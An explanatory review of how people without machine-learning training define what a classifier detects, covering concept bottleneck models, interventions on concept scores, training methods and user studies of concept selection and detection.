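# How people without machine-learning training specify what a classifier detects: concept labelling and concept bottleneck models

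## Background: classifiers, concepts and the concept bottleneck model

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image or a text, to a category. Email programs use one to detect junk mail. A hospital might want one that grades arthritis on X-rays, and a dietitian one that picks out photographs of healthy food. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are inputs that someone has already assigned to the right category. For a long time, nearly everyone who built classifiers was an engineer trained in machine learning.

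Research on how people without machine-learning training could specify a classifier follows two lines. Some researchers build tools that let users define their own classifier by describing what to detect, labelling a modest number of examples and reviewing the model's errors. Others work on concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which first score a set of attributes with readable names, such as "bone spur" or "striped chest", and then predict the category from those scores alone. A person can read and overwrite the scores. But the attributes have usually come from researchers or an existing dataset, and seldom from the person who will use the model, so results about CBMs do not necessarily apply to user-defined classifiers, or vice versa.

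### The person who knows and the person who builds

Building a classifier usually involves several people, each with part of the knowledge it requires. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017), a position paper from Microsoft Research, outlines the process in a product group. A problem owner collects data and writes labelling guidelines, which hired labellers apply to, say, 50,000 examples. The problem owner reviews the labels and may discover that the guidelines were wrong or the examples unsuitable, in which case the process starts again. A machine-learning expert then chooses the algorithm, engineers work on the features (the measurable properties from which the model predicts), and the group tests the result on a fraction of its live traffic. One round typically takes weeks. This account is based on experience, without measurements, but it shows a weakness in the process,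 which is that the problem owner's intent reaches the model only through written guidelines and other people's interpretation of them.

Simard and colleagues argue that people cannot just write a better guideline, because they do not know what procedure they follow when they judge an example. If they did, they could program it and would not need machine learning. They can still look at an example and label it. Sometimes they can also name a simpler question whose answer makes the judgement easier, and they get better at this with practice.

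When engineers start building a classifier, what the client wants may not yet exist in any finished form. An instruction like "classify the proposals by theme" leaves open what counts as a theme, where the theme names should come from, and who will judge whether the result is good enough. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) traced 15 months of work on a classifier for Brazil's national participation platform, where citizens had submitted more than 60,000 proposals. The researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project artefacts, such as scripts, presentations and meeting notes, then interviewed six participants to test and fill out their account. Only 40% of the 95 had been explicitly recorded in a project document. Nobody was responsible for the most important one, the list of categories. The team first let an algorithm group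 the proposals. Somebody then suggested a federal administration taxonomy as a point of comparison, and it gradually became the standard, although its language was far from the citizens' own. The study covers a single project, on which the first author worked as an engineer, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

In other cases one person does have a meaning in mind, and the trouble is that nobody else shares it. Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *Agile Modeling*, use the example of "gourmet tuna". A graduate student may count a well-made tuna sandwich; a sushi chef may not. The standard remedy for disagreement among labellers is a majority vote, which is no use to the chef, who wants a classifier for the chef's notion and not the crowd's. Even objects that look uncontroversial have this problem. One participant in their study, who had received only the name "stop sign" and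 a brief description, decided that signs standing in traffic counted and that drawings, stickers and posters of stop signs did not. Nothing in the phrase settles that. (The chef, incidentally, is a non-expert only in the sense used here. On tuna the chef is the authority.)

### Two meanings of "concept"

Research papers use the word "concept" for two different things. Simard and colleagues define a concept as "a mapping from any example to a label value", such as a function that returns one for a web page containing a cooking recipe and zero for any other page. Stretcu and colleagues use the word in the same way for "gourmet tuna". In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, however, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) call "bone spur" a concept and the arthritis grade the "target" that the model predicts from it.

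The target concept is what the finished classifier is meant to detect, such as "healthy food". A component concept is a nameable attribute that helps to decide whether the target concept applies, such as "fried". The same attribute can play either role. Somebody compiling a guide to fish and chip shops might want a classifier for "fried", which would then be the target concept and have components of its own. Simard and colleagues call a concept a "feature" when it is used inside a model, and they use "decomposition" to mean expressing a more complex concept in terms of simpler ones.

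A classifier can go wrong at either level. The model may give a plate of battered fish a low score for "fried", or it may score "fried" correctly but give that score too little weight. Both errors lead to the same wrong label, but they need different repairs.

### Embeddings, zero-shot classifiers and the F1 score

Most current systems start from an embedding rather than from raw pixels or words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained model uses to represent an image or text, so that similar items are close together. Some pretrained models place images and text in the same space, so a photograph of seared tuna is close to the phrase "seared tuna".

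That makes it possible to build a zero-shot classifier, which needs only a description and no labelled examples of the task. Stretcu and colleagues build theirs by comparing the embedding of an image with the embedding of the target concept's name. They compute the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the concept is gourmet tuna, a high value means the image probably shows it. A later method is to use a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text together. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) includes such a baseline, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a user's initial description and judges each image directly. Both methods require almost no effort from the user, so researchers use zero-shot classifiers as baselines. Their weakness, as the stop-sign case shows, is that a description contains only the decisions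 its author thought to include.

Researchers mostly report three numbers to describe how well a classifier or detector performs. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the true cases that it detects. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

A real phishing detector shows why plain accuracy will not do. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a CBM that labels emails as fraudulent or legitimate by way of six component concepts. One of these is whether the email urges the reader to open or download an attachment. In a test set of 1,000 emails, 67 did so. The detector for this concept reached a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.07 and an F1 score of 0.14, figures that fit a detector which flagged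 seven emails, five of them rightly, and missed the other 62. Its accuracy would still come out at about 94%, simply because most emails have no such request. The detector for time pressure, a much more frequent concept, scored 0.88, 0.94 and 0.91. (These scores measure agreement with the dataset's own concept labels, which language models had produced with expert annotations as a guide, so they are not quite a measure of truth.)

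### How a concept bottleneck model works

A CBM consists of two functions in a row. The first, g, takes an input x and returns a list of scores c, one for each component concept. Each part of g that scores one concept is a concept detector. The second function, f, is the label predictor: it takes the scores and returns the label. The whole model is therefore

label = f(c), where c = g(x).

The model is called a "bottleneck" because f receives only the concept scores c, so the image or email can influence the label only through those scores. Koh and colleagues contrast this with two designs that look similar. In the first, engineers train an ordinary network to output concepts as an extra task alongside the label. Changing a concept score there doesn't change the label, because the label doesn't depend on it. In the second, f receives both the concept scores and the raw input. Changing a score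 then has some effect on the label, but the model may still be detecting the same attribute directly from the input, so nobody can alter one concept in isolation.

Because the label depends only on the scores, a person can correct the scores and update the label without rerunning the detectors or retraining the model. This correction, called an intervention, replaces c with a corrected list c′ and recomputes the label as f(c′). If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an image artefact, she changes that one score and gets a new grade.

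An intervention of this kind changes the model's predicted concept values and does not show what would happen if the world changed. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical case of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Producing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis, but correcting a wrong swelling score may still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is evidence of arthritis.

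The design also assumes that the concept scores contain everything in the input that matters for the label. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) state this formally in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of the field, as the requirement that the label be independent of the input once the concept scores are known. Often the scores leave out something relevant. For example, a suspicious sender address is strong evidence of phishing, but none of the six concepts in Bogani and colleagues' detector covers it. They removed the addresses from the emails in their study so that participants would not rely on a clue that the model lacked. Outside a study, a CBM without a concept for the sender would have to either do without that clue or pick it up through the scores of other concepts, a problem known as leakage.

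In newer CBMs, g itself usually has two stages. A pretrained model turns the input into an embedding, and the concept scores are computed from the embedding. Bogani and colleagues use a fixed text-embedding model, followed by one small yes-or-no classifier per concept. Their label predictor is a logistic regression, which gives each concept a weight, adds up the weighted scores and converts the sum into a probability.

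### A worked example: three concepts for phishing

The example uses three of their six concepts, which are enough to show the arithmetic. "Time pressure" means the email stresses deadlines or the need for rapid action. "Attachment interaction" means it encourages the reader to open, download or otherwise use an attached file. "Reply request" means it invites a response. In their data, the first two are associated with fraud and a reply request with a legitimate message. As in their model, scores run from −1 (absent) to +1 (present) and there is no constant term. The weights, scores and email are invented.

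Suppose an email asks the recipient to open an attached invoice and confirm receipt before noon. The detectors respond strongly to the deadline and the request for confirmation but miss the attachment. A person reading the email sees the mistake and sets "attachment interaction" to +1.

| Component concept | Weight (invented) | Detector's score | Weight × score | Score after correction | Weight × score |
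|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | +1.2 | +0.9 | +1.08 | +0.9 | +1.08 |
| Attachment interaction | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.56 | +1.0 | +0.80 |
| Reply request | −1.0 | +0.9 | −0.90 | +0.9 | −0.90 |
| Sum z | | | −0.38 | | +0.98 |
| Probability of fraud | | | 0.41 | | 0.73 |

The last row comes from the logistic function, probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any sum z to a number between 0 and 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the email is classified as "legitimate" before the correction and "fraudulent" after it. The correction raised one score by 1.7, which, multiplied by its weight of 0.8, raised the sum by 1.36.

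The correction makes the concept score true, but it can make the label wrong. If the invoice is genuine, the model labelled the email correctly before the correction and incorrectly after it, either because the weights are wrong or because the model lacks a concept that distinguishes an expected invoice from an unexpected one. The intervention applies only to this email and does not change the weights, so the next attachment that the detector misses will need its own correction. To affect every later prediction, someone has to make a model edit, which changes the concepts or their weights.

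The interface also limits what users can correct. Bogani and colleagues show each concept as a box, blue if the model has detected it and grey if not. Clicking a grey box sets the score to +1, clicking a blue box sets it to −1, and a second click restores the original value. This is easy to use, but it hides intermediate scores. If the score for time pressure had been 0.05 instead of 0.9, the corrected email would show the same three blue boxes, but the probability of fraud would be 0.49 and the label would be "legitimate". A user who is sure about the deadline cannot raise the score, because clicking the blue box would mark time pressure as absent. The researchers warned participants that the same combination of boxes could come with different labels.

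A missed attachment is a realistic error, given that detector's recall of 0.07. Perhaps more surprisingly, such misses barely affect the overall result. The real model labelled 92.3% of the test emails correctly, compared with 93% when the researchers gave the label predictor the dataset's own concept values instead of the detected ones. Attachment requests are rare and other concepts often point to the same label, so a model can have a nearly useless detector for one of its named concepts and still seem accurate to anyone who checks only the labels.

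### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training g and f. The methods differ in the inputs f receives during training, which affects how much labelling the builder needs and how well interventions work later.

In independent training, the concept detectors (g) learn from inputs with concept labels, and the label predictor (f) learns from true concept values paired with final labels. The two parts can be trained on different data. Bogani and colleagues also built a CBM that tells two species of sparrow apart, training its detectors on 4,745 photographs of other birds and its label predictor on 51 photographs of the two sparrows. In use, however, f receives g's predictions, which may contain errors that were absent from f's training data.

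In sequential training, the builder first trains the detectors as above, then freezes them and trains f on their outputs so that f can adjust to their systematic errors. This second step needs inputs with final labels but no further concept labels.

In joint training, both parts learn at the same time, by minimising

label loss + λ × concept loss,

where each loss measures how far the predictions are from the annotations. Joint training needs examples that carry both kinds of label, plus a decision about λ, which sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that is free to ignore the concepts. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

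Knab and colleagues summarize the trade-offs found in later work. Joint training lets the parts adapt to each other but makes leakage more likely. Sequential training reduces leakage, but interventions can still have odd effects because users don't know what scores the detectors typically produce, and those are the scores f was trained on. Independent training suits interventions best, but both parts need concept labels, which are often hard to get. They find that no approach dominates the field. A few recent models need no training because large pretrained models perform both steps.

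### The first results: knees and birds

Predicting through named attributes is older than the term "concept bottleneck model" (CBM). Koh and colleagues cite systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals this way. Neural networks trained directly from input to label soon became more accurate. In their 2020 paper, Koh and colleagues aimed to show that a neural network could predict through attributes without losing accuracy. The networks they used are now old and their numerical results are mainly of historical interest, but most later work on CBMs starts from their set-up.

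The researchers used two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. Its label is a four-step grade of osteoarthritis severity, and its component concepts are ten clinical attributes, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In both cases the available annotations determined the concepts. The knee data came with 18 clinical attributes, but the researchers dropped eight, including cysts, because almost no X-rays showed them and keeping them made the grades less accurate. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a radiologist who cares about cysts might have kept them.

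| Model | Knee X-rays: typical error in the grade, on a scale of 0 to 3 | Birds: share of wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| CBM, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| CBM, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not worsen predictions and perhaps improved them slightly. A sequentially trained CBM also needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the standard network. On the birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy slightly with joint training and by more than six percentage points with the other two methods. The researchers also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and a different kind during testing. The standard network then misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, and the joint CBM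 48.2%. Both error rates are high, but the CBM relied less on the background, presumably because several species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds.

CBMs became interesting for human control because interventions on their concepts improved their predictions. When the researchers replaced two of the ten predicted knee concepts with their true values, the typical error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave a slightly higher error than the other methods when no concepts were replaced and the lowest error when all ten were, as one would expect from how its label predictor learns. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after the researchers had corrected several groups of attributes.

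Interventions could also fail. A jointly trained knee model with a very low λ learned concept scores that did not match the real concepts well, and giving it the true values made its grades slightly worse. Interventions on the knee models also helped less when f was a weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, even though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. It deserves to be better known because a weighted sum is the form of f that a lay user is most likely to understand.

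In these experiments, the corrections came from an automatic lookup of the "true values" in the dataset's annotations, which the paper calls an oracle, rather than from a person. For the knees, usually a single radiologist had recorded the values long before the model existed. For the birds, crowdworkers without birding expertise had labelled the photographs, and the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings in the data, all crows were given black wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which uses the same two datasets, points out that two X-rays with the same grade can therefore have different concept values, while all training photographs of one bird species have identical ones. An intervention on a bird photograph thus gives the model a fact about the species it is meant to predict, and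 a person looking at one badly lit bird has no such source to draw on.

Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the set-up assumes that experts never misidentify an attribute and that birds of one species never differ in their attributes. They also write that showing a real benefit for a radiologist working with the model would take more careful human studies. Their experiments establish that supplying correct concept values can improve the predicted label. Only user studies can show whether people supply correct values for the right concepts and benefit from doing so.

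### The field in 2026

Research on CBMs has grown quickly since then. Knab and colleagues surveyed two works from 2020, two from 2021, six from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images, so the phishing detector above is somewhat unusual. The label predictor is most often linear, computing a weighted sum as in the worked example.

The survey separates two questions that earlier papers tended to treat as one. "Concept semantics" covers which concepts a model should use and what they mean, while "concept grounding" covers how the model connects each concept to patterns in the data. In the early papers, a dataset's annotations determined both. More recent papers often use a language model to propose the concepts and a VLM to detect them. This saves much of the labelling but makes the builder dependent on what those models have learned.

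People are rarely the source of the concepts. In the survey's table of more than one hundred works, only seven list human input under concept semantics, and in some of these the person only names patterns that an algorithm has already found. Knab and colleagues also describe user studies as scarce, and say that the existing ones often test whether the concept names make sense to people, and less often whether people can use the model's explanations. The CBM literature therefore covers in some detail what happens after someone has fixed a list of concepts. Most of the evidence on how a dietitian or a sushi chef would arrive at such a list comes from the tools that let users define a classifier themselves.

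## How users name concepts and break them into parts

Simard and colleagues argue that a person must be able to split a target concept into component concepts and rearrange them afterwards. They use the example of someone building a classifier for web pages about gardening. She labels pages about botanical gardens as gardening, then later decides that they do not belong there, so all her labels on those pages are wrong. If she had labelled them "botanical gardens" and made that concept a part of "gardening", she could remove the whole group by changing one relationship, however many pages it contained.

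The split helps the person here, not the learning algorithm. She can change her mind without relabelling, and her decision is recorded for colleagues to read. But she has to have set the right examples apart. If she separated botanical gardens and her doubts turn out to be about shops selling garden furniture, she will still have to relabel.

In other cases, splitting does help the algorithm. Suppose a café's set lunch includes a starter or a dessert but not both, and a classifier has to recognise valid orders from two scores, A for "has a starter" and B for "has a dessert", each 0 or 1. A logistic regression computes w₁A + w₂B + b and accepts the order if the sum is positive. It must reject an order with neither, so b < 0. It must accept an order with just one, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b, which is positive, so any weights that handle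 those orders correctly also accept an order with both. Simard and colleagues describe the problem in abstract form and point out that a third component, "A and B together", solves it. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a constant of −0.5, the sum is +0.5 for exactly one course and −0.5 otherwise. Most CBMs also end in a weighted sum, so a person who names all the right attributes may still have to name a combination of them.

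Simard and colleagues compare programming with breaking a concept into parts. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris in a month, and all thought they probably could, presumably because engineers know how to break the job into modules. A student two weeks into a programming course may know the whole language and still have no idea where to start. A dietitian who has never built a classifier is probably more like the student, and may need help breaking a concept into parts.

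In *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?* (2019), Ramos, Ng and colleagues gave subject-matter experts office materials and had other people play the learning system, so that no interface would limit what the experts could express. The experts offered knowledge that went beyond labels. In *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching*, Ng, Suh and Ramos studied how people break down what they know for a machine, and noted that little was known about this.

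### Sketching a model from named concepts

*Model Sketching* (Lam, Freitas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which participants expressed their knowledge as concepts, relationships between concepts and rules for combining them. The participants never saw their concepts at work and struggled to picture how a model would use them, which made it hard to put subtler knowledge into words. Lam and colleagues' tool shows the user a working version of each concept within seconds.

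The user needs a table of about 40 to 50 examples, such as social media posts with a text and an image. She types a word or short phrase, such as "profanity" or "sarcasm", and chooses whether it applies to the text or the image. A pretrained model (GPT-3 for text, CLIP for images) scores every post for that concept without further training. The tool sorts the posts by score, so she can check whether the top posts match what she means by "sarcasm" and try a different word if they don't. She can also join concepts with AND or OR, which would supply the combined component that the set-lunch classifier lacked.

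She then selects some of her concepts, and the tool uses them to fit a simple model, by default a linear regression, to her ratings of the posts. For each post she sees the concept scores, the predicted rating and its distance from hers, and she can add a concept to address an error. A model built only from such concepts fits the definition of a CBM, but here the user has written the list of concepts. Lam and colleagues call the model a sketch because it is meant for trying out ideas before anyone builds the full model.

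Seventeen machine-learning practitioners tested the tool. Each rated 40 internet memes on whether a social media site should remove them, then had about half an hour to build a model from 20 of the memes, with the other 20 held back as a test. Participants created an average of 12.2 concepts each, about half of which no other participant created. They had written down at least three concepts before they began. During the session they averaged 8.5 separate ideas, 5.0 of which were not on that first list. One participant started with profanity, moved on to racism, then noticed that the racist memes were often aimed at Muslims and tried Islamophobia. Even these practitioners started with incomplete lists, and they found many of the missing concepts by looking at the model's errors.

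The concept scores agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels (mean F1 of 0.58 for text and 0.60 for images). On the held-back memes, the participants' best models had a higher F1 score than a single GPT-3 prompt that labelled memes as hateful or not, but the models' numerical ratings were slightly further from the participants' own. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones used in this study, so these numbers are a poor guide to what the method could achieve now.

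The participants' habits are more likely to carry over. When the first word they tried for an idea gave poor results, they often assumed that the model could not handle the idea and dropped it, though another word might have worked. Some kept to concrete terms that they expected the model to recognise. Others added very narrow concepts to fix individual errors. This can lead to overfitting, where results improve on the examples at hand but not on new ones, and the models did do worse on the held-back memes.

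That last habit casts doubt on Simard and colleagues' claim that features chosen by a person are immune to overfitting. They reason that a teacher will prefer the word "recipe" to the word "the" as a sign of a recipe page, even if "the" happens to work better on the training set, because she is thinking about pages in general. This is plausible for concepts she thinks of before looking at the data, but much less so for concepts she invents to fix an error. Their recommended teaching procedure also has her add features in response to errors.

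The Model Sketching study provides only indirect evidence about non-experts, because all 17 participants had substantial experience with machine learning and with the programming notebooks in which the tool runs. Some still overfitted despite this experience. Naming a concept such as "sarcasm" takes no training in machine learning, and several participants said the tool would be useful to non-technical people. Lam and colleagues describe such use as a future opportunity but did not test it.

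Lam and colleagues also tried the method with a restaurant reviewer, who had ranked six factors by importance: taste, quality, presentation, "vibes", service and price. A model fitted to the reviewer's past ratings gave taste and quality large positive weights, as expected, but gave presentation and vibes large negative ones. Lam and colleagues conclude that these two mattered less to the reviewer's ratings than the reviewer intended. That may be right, but in a weighted sum, a concept can also get a negative weight because it overlaps with another concept that already has a large positive one, so the weights are weak evidence of what the reviewer values.

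### Letting a language model do the splitting

*Modeling Collaborator* (2024) automates most of this work. The user supplies little more than the concept's name and a short description, which a language model expands into detailed prompts through a chain of steps, each building on the previous step's output. The system then uses the prompts to classify images and gives a written rationale for each decision.

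The researchers compared its decisions with labels from the users in Stretcu and colleagues' *Agile Modeling* study. Their main baseline was PaLI-X, a VLM used as a zero-shot classifier. The F1 score rose by 15% for hateful memes, 6% for healthy dishes and 5% for stop signs. The gain for stop signs is less surprising given how much that name leaves unspecified. Just over a quarter of the concepts gained 4% or more. The improvement across all concepts was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but small where PaLI-X already did well.

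*Agile Deliberation* reports a later test of the same method with newer models, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to split the concepts. The paper calls the nine participants non-experts because they had no professional experience of content moderation, which is not quite the sense used here. They worked on two concepts, "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each participant then labelled 200 images per concept, and these labels served as the standard. Each concept had two groups because the participants were also trying out two other tools.

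| Concept and group | Zero-shot: precision | recall | F1 | Automatic splitting: precision | recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, group 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Paid to play, group 2 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Healthy food, group 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Healthy food, group 2 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

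Splitting concepts into parts made the classifier stricter every time, so precision rose and recall fell. The F1 score rose slightly in three groups and fell in the fourth.

The zero-shot classifier found nearly all the images that either of the two healthy-food groups considered healthy, but group 1 agreed with only 33% of its detections and group 2 with 73%. The researchers attributed this to some participants having a more complicated notion of healthy food than others. A short description alone doesn't give a language model enough information to distinguish between these participants.

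The participants in group 2 also wrote definitions by hand and could refer to the automatically generated prompts. Their definitions reached F1 scores of 0.51 for "paid to play" and 0.79 for "healthy food", which are 0.04 and 0.01 higher than the scores for automatic splitting. With so few participants, these differences don't show that either method is better.

### Whether people choose good concepts

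Tools like Model Sketching rely on people to choose concepts that are useful for prediction. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, tested this with a bird classifier that can predict the species from any subset of 28 attributes, such as wing colour or bill length. During training, they hid a different random selection of attributes each time by setting those scores to zero, and added a second list with a 1 for each attribute that remained and a 0 for each hidden one. With three attributes and the second hidden, the label predictor would receive (c₁, 0, c₃, 1, 0, 1). The second list lets the predictor distinguish a hidden attribute from one whose score is zero.

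An algorithm then looks for the most useful attributes for each photograph. It starts with all 28 and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves the model's prediction most certain. With six attributes left, the model identified 76.1% of the birds correctly, about the same as with all 28.

To compare this with human choices, the researchers recruited 30 people in the US through Prolific, an online platform. Each person saw 30 bird photographs and ticked the attributes they considered relevant for predicting the species. Selections for the same photograph varied widely, differing by 9.6 attributes on average. The model was less accurate when it received only the ticked attributes than when it received the same number picked at random, whatever that number was.

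The participants did worse than chance, so they must have shared a preference for the wrong attributes. They seem to have preferred the easy ones. They often ticked "shape" and "bill length", which the algorithm rarely kept, and seldom ticked "nape colour" or "under tail colour", which some said they had trouble understanding.

This is evidence that people may choose badly from a given list, but not that they name bad concepts, because the participants only ticked boxes on a list that came with the dataset. Barker and colleagues note that the participants were not necessarily bird experts, and that the test measures how informative an attribute is for the model, which may differ from its value to a person identifying the bird. The dataset also assigns attributes by species, which may have put the participants at a disadvantage. Nape colour can help the model even when the photograph hides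 the nape, but a person who ticks only what she can see will miss it.

The easy attributes are also more practical, because someone who does not know what a nape is cannot tell whether the model has scored its colour correctly. The six attributes that give the best predictions may therefore be a poor choice for someone who must check and correct the model's scores.

### How many concepts people will read

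A list can also be too long. Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 attributes, and some other methods of explaining a model through concepts use hundreds. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports a study of how many concepts people can cope with. Its 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and on average rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

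Participants saw a photograph of a scene and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked which were present. They also saw how each concept counted for or against four possible scene types, and guessed which type the model had predicted. A separate group saw ten example images for each scene type instead of concepts.

| What participants received | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised, out of those present | Accuracy in predicting the model's output |
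|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images only | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of choosing the scene type that scored highest on the concepts participants marked. Longer lists took more time and led people to overlook a larger share of the concepts, without improving predictions of the model's output. Even a list of eight concepts was barely better than a few example images.

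The researchers then asked participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and showed them how much more of the model's behaviour the longer ones would explain. The most popular choice was 16, with 33% of the votes, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% chose 64. The paper recommends staying under 32, but nearly three quarters of participants chose 16 or fewer, so 32 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical preference. The participants were all reading concepts that came from someone else. People might manage a longer list if they wrote it themselves, though at the pace of the Model Sketching participants, writing 32 concepts would take more than an hour.

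*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* also found that the parts of a concept may be harder for a model to detect than the whole. On a measure of detection quality that runs to 100, a model scored 43.3 for recognising bathrooms, while a detector for toilets scored 39.9, and the four other concepts used to explain "bathroom" also scored lower than the scene as a whole. The comparison somewhat favours the scene, because a full neural network had learned to recognise scenes, whereas the detectors for the parts were simple linear models. Still, a user who splits "bathroom" into "toilet" and "shower" to make the task easier cannot assume that the model will detect these more reliably, even if people recognise them easily.

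### Who should write the list

In *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, Pinhanez (2019) argues that experts should teach a machine through concepts and definitions, much as they would teach a person, partly because labels leave out some of what they know. Pinhanez compares expecting a machine to recover this knowledge from labels to hoping to turn ground beef back into a steak. Experts in fields such as health and law also disagree with one another, so there may be no single correct list of concepts for a machine to find.

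When researchers write the concept list for a CBM, they may want different things from it than a user would. For their sparrow classifier, Bogani and colleagues kept only attributes whose recorded values differed between the two species, then excluded those open to subjective interpretation, such as the main colour of the bird's body. This makes sense in an experiment that needs right and wrong answers, but for "healthy food", a user most needs to define the subjective attributes herself.

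Algorithms can write or choose a list of concepts much faster than people can. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several selection algorithms on the bird dataset, which originally had 312 attributes. They picked the same 112 that most researchers use, and with only 80 attributes they came within 0.6% of the same performance. The standard 112 come from a simple rule that keeps the attributes typical of at least ten species, so the result is weaker evidence that algorithms outperform human judgement than it may seem.

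Lists written by language models have had more obvious faults. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) collects examples from three published methods for classifying bird photographs. The lists included "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a diamond. The methods' own filtering had not removed these. One of the three methods was LaBo (2023), whose lists are still in use. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reuses them to make its results comparable with earlier work, but has a newer language model write new concepts for each category when the purpose is to interpret the classifier.

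Such faults appear to reduce accuracy somewhat. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a general, predefined set of concepts beat sets written by a language model by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points on four networks. The paper attributes the difference to spurious correlations and invented associations in the machine-written sets. Newer language models probably make fewer such mistakes. The result is evidence against one kind of machine-written list, but it does not show that users would write better ones, because the general set did not come from users either.

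Accuracy is a more natural test of an attribute list for birds than for healthy food. A bird's species does not depend on who is asking, so researchers can score any list by how well it predicts the species. For "healthy food", the user decides which labels are correct, so a list that works for one person can fail for another. The two groups in *Agile Deliberation* did not even agree on what the zero-shot classifier had got right. The tool in that paper therefore has a language model propose component concepts and lets the user decide whether each one counts for the target concept, counts against it or should be removed. It is easy to remove an irrelevant attribute, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" from a list about birds, but harder to notice what is missing. Model Sketching participants mostly noticed missing concepts only once they saw examples and errors.

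## How a named concept becomes a detector

After someone adds "fried" to a list of component concepts, the classifier still needs a way to detect it. Builders usually train a detector on many labelled examples, derive one from a small set of example images, compare each image with a phrase, or ask a language model or vision-language model a question. Each successive method takes less work from the person and relies more on what a pretrained model has learned.

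In the formulas below, e is the embedding of the input, and e · w means multiplying each number in e by the matching number in w and adding up the results.

### Labelled examples

The user goes through a set of inputs and marks for each one whether the concept is present. A learning algorithm then finds weights w and a constant b so that

score = e · w + b

is positive for examples with the concept and negative for those without it. Bogani and colleagues use a support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

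Their detectors used six concepts for each task, which required 6,384 concept values for 1,064 emails and 28,470 for 4,745 bird photographs. The researchers took these values from existing datasets. Someone labelling from scratch at five seconds per judgement would spend nearly nine hours on the emails and nearly 40 on the birds. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a task with m concepts takes m times as much work to annotate.

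Even that many labels may be too few for a rare concept. Bogani and colleagues' detector for attachment requests missed nearly all of them. If such requests were as rare in the training emails as in the test set, the detector had only about 70 positive examples to learn from. The embedding may also have contributed, because it compresses a whole email into one list of numbers. If a passing mention of an attachment barely changes those numbers, more labels will not help much.

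### A direction learned from example images

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to test whether a trained network makes use of a given concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a CBM from them. For each concept they took 50 pairs of images, with and without the concept, and ran them through a network that somebody had already trained for another purpose. An SVM separates the two groups of embeddings, as before. The builder keeps only the vector c at right angles to the boundary, which points from the images without the concept towards the images with it. The score is how far a new embedding reaches in that direction:

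score = (e · c) / |c|²

where |c| is the length of c.

The arithmetic is almost the same as for labelled examples, but the examples need not belong to the task. A collection of striped things can supply the direction for "striped" to a classifier of zebras or shirts. On the bird dataset, an ordinary CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to perform as well.

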